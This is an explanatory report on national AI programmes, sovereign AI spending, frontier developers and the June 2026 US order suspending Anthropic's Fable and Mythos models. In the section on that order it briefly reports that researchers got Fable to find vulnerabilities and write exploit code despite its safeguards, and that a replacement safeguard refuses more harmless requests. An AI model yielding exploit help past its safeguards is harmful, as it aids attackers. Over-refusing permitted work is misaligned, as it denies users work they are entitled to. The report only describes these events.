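# National AI programmes and the case for more Western-aligned AI developers

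## The claim and the terms it uses

A national AI programme is government-backed spending or action that builds a country's computing power, models, data, companies or skills in artificial intelligence (AI). India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union fund such programmes. Some advocates of these programmes also claim that the world is better off with more developers competing at the leading edge of AI, provided the newcomers share Western values. Judging that claim requires knowing who the leading developers are, what it takes to become one, and what governments buy when they pay for "national" or "sovereign" AI.

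### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program, translate and analyse, whereas older systems did a single job. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, treat frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI. By that definition, the frontier advances as the best models improve, and a developer that stops improving its own models is no longer at the frontier within months.

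Legislators need a fixed threshold, so they tend to count computation. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI safety disclosure, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties, and that a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations. A computation threshold is easy to apply but only loosely tied to capability, because a developer can use 10^26 operations and still trail the leaders badly. Capability is the more useful test for an argument about competition.

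Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data and staff, and more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Developers link many thousands of specialised chips and first run "pre-training", in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. In "post-training", the model is then rewarded for good answers on purpose-made tasks. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%. This makes specialised data more important relative to raw web text, which American and Chinese developers largely share. Few countries supply advanced chips. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that American firms design most of them and factories in Taiwan and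 South Korea make them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that power is of little use without the chips to turn it into computation. Developers can manage with few staff, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. However, good researchers tend to go where the computing power is, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do.

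The spending is based on an expectation that AI performance will keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect these "scaling laws" to hold. A cheaper route is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many observers credit distillation with much of China's recent progress, but several Chinese laboratories deny this. A developer that relied on distillation would be only partly independent, because its training material would come from the rival it hopes to catch.

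### Who they are in late 2026

The group is small and its leaders change quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The table below uses two rankings. The first is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The November scores for Anthropic and Google come from Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*, and Moonshot's comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The second is the general ranking on Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, for the last week of November, as reported in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A dash means that these sources give no overall score for the developer.

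| Developer | Country | Intelligence Index | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 1507 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | United States | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1527 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| OpenAI | United States | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | outside the top ten |
| Meta | United States | – | 1512 (Muse Wonder) |
| Moonshot AI | China | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1488 (Kimi K3) |
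| Alibaba | China | – | 1484 (Qwen 3.8 Max) |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 (V4.1 Flash) | – |
| Zhipu AI | China | 32 (GLM-5.3) | – |

The order depends heavily on the measure. Arena measures what people like, which may explain why OpenAI does much worse there. OpenAI's score of 57 in the table also predates its newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds the leaders tied at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs below its most expensive setting. A few other firms are close to the group, including SpaceXAI in the United States and Xiaomi and Tencent in China.

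The Chinese firms' place on the list is debatable. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and an estimate that the overall gap could reach nine months. The gap opened less suddenly than the Artificial Analysis index suggests. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests in October, the distance between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, or in this case soon could) jumped from 3 points to 12, and part of that jump must come from the new tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model 12 points behind, still came first on one of the nine tests. On a strict reading, every frontier developer is American. The looser and more common reading includes the Chinese firms, and talk of a contest makes sense only on that reading.

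No developer in a third country qualifies on either reading. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the 10^26 line on estimated computing power as of July 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges South Korea's best models impressive for their budgets but not on a par with the leaders. Concentration is milder in counts of all models, which are not limited to the most advanced. According to a World Bank analysis summarised in VnEconomy's *Các mô hình AI trên thế giới*, the United States accounts for 50% of the models in Epoch AI's database, China for 24%, the United Kingdom for 5.2% and Canada for 3.1%. States with economic or regulatory weight but no frontier developer are called middle powers.

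### Strategies, programmes and sovereign AI

Public debate uses three terms almost interchangeably, and the differences decide whether a given announcement has any bearing on the claim.

A national AI strategy is a document that sets a country's goals for AI. Malta, for instance, has published a revised strategy to fit the EU's AI Act. A strategy does not always come with funding. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks how many countries have a strategy, and warns that these figures show policy intent rather than progress.

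In a national AI programme, a government spends money on AI or builds it. These programmes vary in size and aim. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.14 billion and combines state-backed computing infrastructure with multilingual models that private Indian firms develop. Taiwan began a $7.4 million project in 2023 to produce TAIDE, a chatbot model meant as an alternative to Chinese ones. Its engineers made it by training Meta's Llama further on Taiwanese government and media data, according to Lawfare. TAIDE may serve Taiwan well, but it is built on a foreign base model and does not add to the number of frontier developers.

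Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a state can use and govern without another state's permission. Such permission can be withdrawn, as in June 2026, when a US directive obliged Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models until Washington lifted the order. Stanford HAI divides sovereign AI into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent, and a country can control some of these layers while relying on other countries for the rest. Japan's Noetra initiative, for example, is sovereign in data and models but not in chips. Japanese companies supply the factory data and will own the resulting models for robots and industry, but the planned computing cluster consists of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

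Singh and Sengupta put this into a formula. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), computing power (C), control over models (M) and fit with local norms (N), and define sovereignty as a weighted sum:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

The weights add up to one and reflect the government's priorities. Spending on any pillar has diminishing returns. Control over models gets a boost from the product of D and C, so a country with plenty of data and no computing power gains nothing from the combination. The formula captures the idea that sovereignty is a matter of degree. It is less good at representing the risk that worries governments most. In a sum, a high score for data can make up for a low one for chips, but a supplier that cuts off the chips stops the whole programme.

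### The claim in five premises

Stated as an argument, the case for national programmes as a source of Western-aligned competition runs as follows.

1. National programmes add frontier developers.
2. Those developers are aligned with Western values in a sense that matters, whether by jurisdiction, by their own commitments or by how their models behave.
3. More independent developers bring benefits that fewer would not.
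4. The benefits outweigh the added pressure to race, that is, to go faster or do less safety work than a developer would choose if its rivals did the same.
5. Rival developers can still coordinate on safety.

If all five premises hold, governments have a reason beyond their own borders to fund national programmes. The first premise, a forecast about industry, matters most for policy. If it is false, the other four might still hold for a private start-up in California, but they would give governments no reason to pay. The third premise is about the benefit of adding one more developer rather than the benefit of competition over monopoly, since at least three American companies already compete within a few points of each other. The fifth premise partly supports the fourth, because the pressure to race is smaller where rivals can agree on testing or pace. Someone who expects no such agreement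 needs much larger benefits to reach the same conclusion.

Real positions accept some of these premises and reject others. Brookings accepts much of the motive but rejects the first premise outright, arguing that no middle power can match the United States or China from chips to applications. It recommends pooled investment in industrial AI to gain bargaining power, and supports using American or Chinese open-weight models wherever they can be adapted securely. This makes a good case for national programmes, though not as a way to create frontier developers. Anton Leicht, an analyst whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, is more critical. He considers the push for sovereignty a misjudgement that leaves middle powers on the periphery, and thinks they should concentrate on how AI is deployed.

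*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues most forcefully for the third premise. It argues that states that cannot build frontier models face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt foreign systems, the supplier's government can restrict service, withhold the best capabilities or impose bad terms of trade. If they hold back, they go without the technology. The argument covers American as well as Chinese suppliers, so an advocate who accepts it also wants independence from Washington, and has little reason to rely on the second premise if "Western" means everyone on America's side. It is just as coherent to think Western leadership very important and still prefer one joint effort to several competing ones. Someone with that view could favour a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,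 an NPT for AI* (2025) considers among other options.

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* disputes the fourth premise. It argues that when American executives warn officials in Washington about Chinese leadership in AI, the warnings also reach Beijing, where the rational response is to speed up. On this view, the danger comes more from the rhetoric than from the number of companies. If this is right, an extra laboratory in Paris might add little pressure by itself, but the speeches about a contest of civilisations that secured its funding could add a good deal.

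### More developers where, and on whose side?

"More developers" can mean more in the world, more outside the United States, or more on the Western side of a contest with China. Advocates often switch between these meanings without saying so, although a new developer can fit one and not another. A new frontier developer in California would add to the number in the world and on the Western side, but it would not help a European ministry worried about the next export directive. Another Chinese frontier developer would add to the number in the world and outside the United States, but no advocate of the claim would count it as a success. A South Korean one would count in all three senses. One in the United Arab Emirates, whose Falcon models are among the better-known national efforts, would count in the first two, and in the third only if a partnership with American firms is enough to make a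 developer Western.

The benefits also differ, because competition on price and quality depends mainly on the total number of developers, while protection against a foreign government cutting off access depends on where the developers and their chips are. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) are concerned with this protection in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, which describes foreign governments "scrambling to respond" to the June restrictions. Their advice leans towards finding a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without, which does not require training a model.

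In a contest with China, the number of Western developers arguably matters only through its effect on the lead of the best Western model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down when safety requires it. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to hold an advantage long enough to spread its values unchallenged, since Chinese laboratories tend to follow within months. The wider gap of late 2026 weakens that argument somewhat, though nine months is still not long. A sixth or seventh Western developer could lengthen the lead by trying ideas the others neglect. It could also shorten the lead by dividing scarce chips and researchers among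 more firms, in which case a policy of adding Western developers would weaken the West's position in the contest used to justify it.

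## How national AI programmes spread

The first national AI plans aimed to build strength in a promising field of research. In 2016 the United States published a plan for federal AI research. Policy specialists usually regard it as the country's first AI strategy, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In March 2017 Canada set aside C$125 million for a national strategy built around research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. That July, China's State Council published a broader plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. General-purpose chatbots did not yet exist, so governments did not have to worry that a foreign company or ministry might cut off access to one.

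The Stimson Center counts more than 60 countries that have announced national or sectoral AI policies since the American plan. Stanford HAI, using data from the consultancy Oxford Insights, finds that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Rich countries still publish strategies, but more slowly, and mainly to consolidate earlier ones. Stanford HAI attributes part of the spread to technical assistance and to governments borrowing policies from each other, which may explain why countries with hardly any AI industry have strategies.

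Public spending on AI remains small beside private investment. The US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI grants, contracts and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025. Federal spending in 2024 was about $5.9 billion, roughly a fiftieth of the 2025 private total, and most of it was research grants from the health department and the National Science Foundation. European governments signed AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, led by the United Kingdom with $1.6 billion, Germany with $505 million and France with $320 million. The European figures are not directly comparable with the American ones because they leave out grants and often record a contract's maximum value instead of what the government paid. They do suggest that spending is accelerating, since Germany committed about 40% of its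 total in 2024.

The shift from planning to building is clearest in computing. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of large state-owned or state-backed AI clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44, largely through EuroHPC, a programme in which European countries share the cost of supercomputers. By 2025 China had 85, North America 41, and the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27. Latin America and the Caribbean had 8, the Middle East and North Africa 3, and South Asia 2. Stanford HAI's counts exclude planned systems, so they understate activity in regions where large projects are still under way.

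### Four types of strategy

In *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 analysis for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers looked in national AI strategies for the three blocs that commentators often describe, and did not find them. The supposed blocs are an American model led by innovation, a European one led by regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. If countries did divide this way, a government's strategy would quickly show whose side its programme was on.

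The study scored the most recent flagship strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not rely on keywords, so two governments could score alike while using different vocabulary. The study then grouped countries with similar scores across all eight themes, which produced four types.

| Type of strategy | Countries in the group include |
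|---|---|
| Balanced, with weight on ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand |
| Growth-oriented, with weight on climate and data | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Ireland, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with weight on the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Argentina, Estonia, Greece, Peru |
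| Light on all eight themes | United Arab Emirates, Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

EU members appear in all four groups. Japan, a close American ally, shares a group with China, and Saudi Arabia shares one with Germany. The priorities in a country's AI strategy are therefore very weak evidence of its alliances or values.

The grouping is based on what governments write about, and a government can write at length about ethics without enforcing anything. It also depends on which document represents a country. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the narrower legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States in a different group. The list of 56 countries is also open to dispute, because it includes Mexico, whose strategy Stanford HAI describes as still under development. Finally, the groups depend on which attributes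 researchers choose. An earlier study, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), rated countries as high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development.

Governments also differ in how they organise the work. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a comparison by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, finds that France has no central body for AI governance and spreads responsibility across existing institutions. Singapore has fewer resources and concentrates them on niches where it thinks it can keep an edge. Clingendael advises the Dutch government to start from its own interests and niches instead of copying either country.

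### Counting funded projects

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed record of what governments have backed. It is a database of individual projects, each of which had to pass three tests to be included.

- A government must support it materially. CNAS looks for a document, such as a contract, a law or an official strategy that names the project, and also for a contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time.
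- The government must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for its security, economy or culture.
- The project must build something substantial, whether computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset. If the budget is public, the government's share must reach $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. If the budget is secret, CNAS judges by signs of scale such as the number of chips.

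The CNAS index excludes the United States and China. It also excludes projects that began before December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, unless they have since received new investment for AI. Regulation without investment, corporate products labelled "sovereign" without government backing, and purchases of off-the-shelf AI do not count either. For example, a British agreement with OpenAI gives 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI said it would also help expand the UK's sovereign AI capability, according to Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI*. The ChatGPT licences alone would not qualify for the index, because they add no British computing power, model or data.

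These rules make the index a count of attempts. A $300,000 project to adapt an existing model and a data centre that costs billions each add one to the total. A shared European programme can add several, because CNAS lists it once and then again for each country that hosts a facility. Announced projects count if a document shows a commitment, even though some will never materialise.

CNAS launched its index of sovereign AI projects in April 2026 and updated it in August with data to the end of June. The updated index page, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 185 projects. The accompanying analysis, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), gives the total as 184, in 67 countries and the European Union. These are about a third of all countries, and together they produce 90% of the world's economic output outside the United States and China. The index lists only one project as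 of January 2023. Governments launched 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is still higher than the total for all of 2024.

Infrastructure accounts for 59% of all projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62% in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026. Asia-Pacific governments started 16 projects in the first half of 2026 and European governments started 13, the first time Asia-Pacific has led. India now has 11 projects, more than any other country. Ten countries entered the index for the first time, all of them lower- or middle-income, including Egypt, Pakistan, Ghana and Papua New Guinea.

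Most national AI programmes are limited. Two-fifths of the countries in the index back just one project, and only a handful, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of computing, models and data. Spending is even more concentrated, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Even these figures may overstate the investment, because CNAS adds together signed contracts, approved budgets and statements of intent.

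Between the April and August versions, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%. About half of the projects added since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner. This looks like a move towards self-reliance, although some governments may not have named their suppliers. Nvidia still provides the chips for 45% of infrastructure projects. CNAS doubts that any country except China could soon build a large computing project without American technology.

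### What governments pay for

The most common instrument is public computing power. The state buys chips or subsidises access to them, and divides time on them among researchers and companies. France spent €25 million on Adastra2, which extends a national supercomputer in Montpellier with 112 AMD processors that academic and industrial researchers can apply to use. The University of Cape Town has a grant of 71 million rand, about $4.2 million, for a shared cluster that it hopes will serve 300 users at five or more institutions by the third year. Machines of this size are suited to research and to adapting existing models. Japan's planned Noetra cluster would have nearly 250 times as many processors as Adastra2.

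Some governments commission a model. Taiwan's TAIDE project, a cheap example at $7.4 million, adapts a foreign model. In South Korea's more ambitious Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, the science ministry backs Korean companies that train models from scratch. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained one of these models, A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The consortium used about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. Anyone can now download the model and use it commercially. The government has not disclosed its share of the cost, but SK Telecom obtained the chips itself, so public backing worked partly by drawing in private money.

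National datasets attract the least investment. Only one government in five in the CNAS index backs a project with an explicit data component, and sums for data alone are hard to find. Exceptions include India's AIKosha platform and an EU project to share language data. In April 2026 the UK invited proposals to create new datasets, as part of a £282 million research and development offer that also covers other support. Governments more often regulate data than fund it. By 2024 East Asia and the Pacific had 77 measures requiring companies to keep certain data in the country or restricting its transfer abroad, compared with 71 in Sub-Saharan Africa and 3 in North America. These laws keep data in the country, but someone still has to collect, clean and license it before developers can train on it.

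With state equity, the government buys shares in a company instead of giving it a grant. It can then profit if the company succeeds and, depending on the size of its stake, has some say over a sale to foreign buyers. The UK's Sovereign AI unit typically invests £1 million to £10 million in each company, which is useful to a new start-up but negligible for a frontier developer.

A government contract can matter more to a young company than a grant, because it brings revenue and a reference for other buyers. However, "sovereign" procurement does not always favour domestic firms. In September 2025 the UK's Ministry of Defence awarded Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a sovereign cloud platform (Voice&Data, *UK MOD taps Google Cloud for sovereign cloud platform*). The ministry gets more control over where its sensitive data is stored and who handles it, but an American company supplies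 the technology. The British scheme for buying from domestic AI start-ups is worth £180 million, less than half as much.

The largest budgets tend to involve foreign partners. Oracle runs Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, Nvidia supplied more than 4,000 of its Blackwell chips, and the local firm Core42 provides the underlying infrastructure. CNAS puts the project's budget at $3.54 billion, but that figure probably covers far more than the cluster. It equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced in 2025 for its entire government digital strategy, and 4,000 chips would cost much less.

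Technology companies now sell such partnerships as a standard product. Nvidia builds "AI factories" with national telecommunications firms, and OpenAI has extended its Stargate data-centre project through agreements in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. The British version, announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and the UK start-up Nscale, could grow to 31,000 chips. A partnership is the quickest way for a government to get advanced computing power in its own country, but the government still relies on a foreign supplier. If that supplier is American, it may have to hand over data under US law even when the data is stored abroad.

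### The UK's Sovereign AI unit

The UK combines most of these instruments in one body. Technology secretary Liz Kendall launched the Sovereign AI unit on 16 April 2026 with £500 million, about 0.2% of American private AI investment in 2025. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, said that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The unit would work at the speed of a venture capital fund, and its investment committee would choose companies without interference from ministers.

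Besides money, the unit offers companies up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and help with access to government data, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Companies that receive investment also get ten free visas for researchers. If a foreign start-up wants to become a British company, the unit pays its legal fees. In return for computing time, some companies granted the unit a right of first refusal, which lets it invest ahead of others when those companies next raise money.

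The unit gives any one company at most a million chip-hours, which is generous for most start-ups. The Korean consortium needed between 1.8 million and 2.7 million chip-hours to pre-train A.X K1, a model below the frontier. Leaving aside differences between chips, the unit's maximum would cover roughly half the training of one such model.

The first investment went to Callosum, a Cambridge start-up whose software spreads AI work across different kinds of chips. Six other companies received computing time for work including drug discovery and coding tools for defence. The second investment, later in April, went to Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leading reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Ineffable wants to build systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human text. Of the companies the unit had backed by then, it comes closest to a potential frontier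 developer, though its method is unproven at that scale. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* notes that the government would not reveal the size of the investment.

Over the following months the unit moved towards hardware. It backed a chip start-up on 3 August. *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* (Dina, 2026) reported a new funding round later that month, with the British fund among the investors. The autumn Budget then added £60 million for investments and £80 million for procurement, a total of £140 million. The government also told the unit to expand into robotics and industrial AI.

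On 11 November the unit invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* puts the funding round at more than £500 million and the company's value at more than £5 billion. Private investors, including Alphabet's fund CapitalG, also took part. The unit does not publish its stakes. If it invested £10 million, the top of its typical range, it supplied at most 2% of the round and owns about 0.2% of the company. A stake of that size can signal official confidence, but it gives the government very little control over where Fractile builds its chips or who buys the company.

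The procurement scheme started more slowly. The first competitions opened on 31 August, when the scheme was worth £100 million. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) explains that smaller firms often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover or track record of larger ones. The scheme therefore allows upfront payment where appropriate and lets companies keep the intellectual property they create.

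The first two contracts followed on 2 December. Arondite, a defence company, won £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword, which received computing time in April, won £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. It hopes to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Together the two contracts use less than 3% of the scheme's £180 million. The next round opens on 7 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

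Both contracts make it easier for the British state to switch between other organisations' models, but neither funds a new one. This sensibly reduces dependence on any single supplier. It also means that the UK's main sovereign AI programme has so far put little into adding a frontier developer, apart from Ineffable.

### Programmes elsewhere

The table below compares the UK unit with eight other programmes. The sums are headline figures from government announcements, except the Emirati one, which is the CNAS figure discussed above. The last column uses the four types from Antoine and Chalmers, who classify individual countries but not the EU as a whole.

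| Jurisdiction | Programme | Headline sum | What the sum covers | Emphasis of national strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI unit (2026) | £500 million, plus £140 million | Stakes in start-ups, research support and procurement | Growth |
| European Union | InvestAI (2025) | €200 billion | Target for public and private money, including €20 billion for very large data centres | – |
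| France | Paris summit pledges (2025) | €109 billion | Mostly private and foreign investment, much of it in data centres | Ethics and regulation |
| Japan | AI and chip support plan (2024) | ¥10 trillion | Public support for semiconductors and AI to fiscal 2030 | Economy and public services |
| South Korea | National AI budget (2026) | About ₩10 trillion | One year of AI spending across ministries | Ethics and regulation |
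| India | IndiaAI Mission (2024) | About $1.14 billion | Computing power, models, data and start-ups | Economy and public services |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | $3.54 billion | Cloud and chips, and probably wider digital services | Light on all themes |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain (2025) | – | State-owned company for data centres, cloud services and Arabic models | Ethics and regulation |
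| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (2024) | C$2 billion | Public supercomputing, private data centres and subsidised access | Ethics and regulation |

These sums count different things, so they cannot be used to rank the programmes. The European and French totals are mainly outside investment, either promised or hoped for, whereas the South Korean figure is a single year's public budget. Japan's plan includes chip factories that would serve carmakers and phone companies as well as AI developers. Canada and India mostly pay for access to computing power, which many small users will share. Saudi Arabia has concentrated its effort in one company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, which gives the state far more control than Britain's minority stakes do.

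A government's strategy is also a poor guide to its spending. The United Arab Emirates has one of the thinnest of the 56 strategies, yet it is one of the two largest spenders in the CNAS index.

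## Why governments want developers of their own

Governments usually give five reasons for wanting AI developers of their own. They worry that a foreign state could cut off access to the best models, and that foreign law gives other governments access to their data. They also want dependable AI for defence, models that work well in their own languages, and a share of the industry's profits. Chatham House, a London think tank, reviewed the approaches of 16 middle powers and the EU, and found that only the United States and China aim to dominate frontier AI. South Korea is among the most ambitious of the rest. Its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government.

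Most governments have narrower aims, and they could meet several of them by running an open-weight model on computers they control. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier developer needs. An aim is therefore a reason to build a frontier developer only if the cheaper option would not meet it.

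### The June 2026 order

The fear of being cut off was mostly theoretical until June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

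Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. In a comment quoted in International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the same exploit demonstration, though it did the testing itself.

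The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

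On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both.

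Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safeguard that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Mythos, the more important of the two models for a foreign government worried about cyber attacks, came back more slowly abroad. When the controls ended, only a set of American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend it to foreign partners.

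### What the order established in law

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that a particular export needs a licence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown says the department took two new steps by treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and treating use of the model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it had none.

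Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the second step is doubtful. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights (its trained parameters), design or code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, but the same rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the country as an export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from one. The order was also much broader than the regulation it cited. It applied equally to Canadians and Britons, while the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses in a few countries such as China and Russia.

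No court has ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose Canadian developers lost access, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The order still showed that Washington can withdraw a commercial model from the whole world within hours.

Since then, formal American policy has moved back towards chips. An interim BIS rule that took effect on 19 November removed a Biden-era control on model weights that the Trump administration had never enforced. The June letter did not rely on that control, so removing the control does not rule out another such letter. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing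 power to Chinese companies. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with exceptions for some American-linked or preapproved buyers. If one of these countries wants independence from American models, it may therefore need American permission to buy the chips.

### How allied governments reacted

The order alarmed politicians of very different views. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from the French centrist Gabriel Attal as well as from Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders on the nationalist right. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes a more modest lesson from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney: "It is never a good idea to have one option." His argument is for having several suppliers, none of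 which has to be Canadian.

Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, urged France and Europe in *Dependence Day* (2026) to build their own frontier research capacity. It also warned that an American company could still switch off its services if they ran from data centres in France. This weakens the case for many "sovereign" cloud partnerships.

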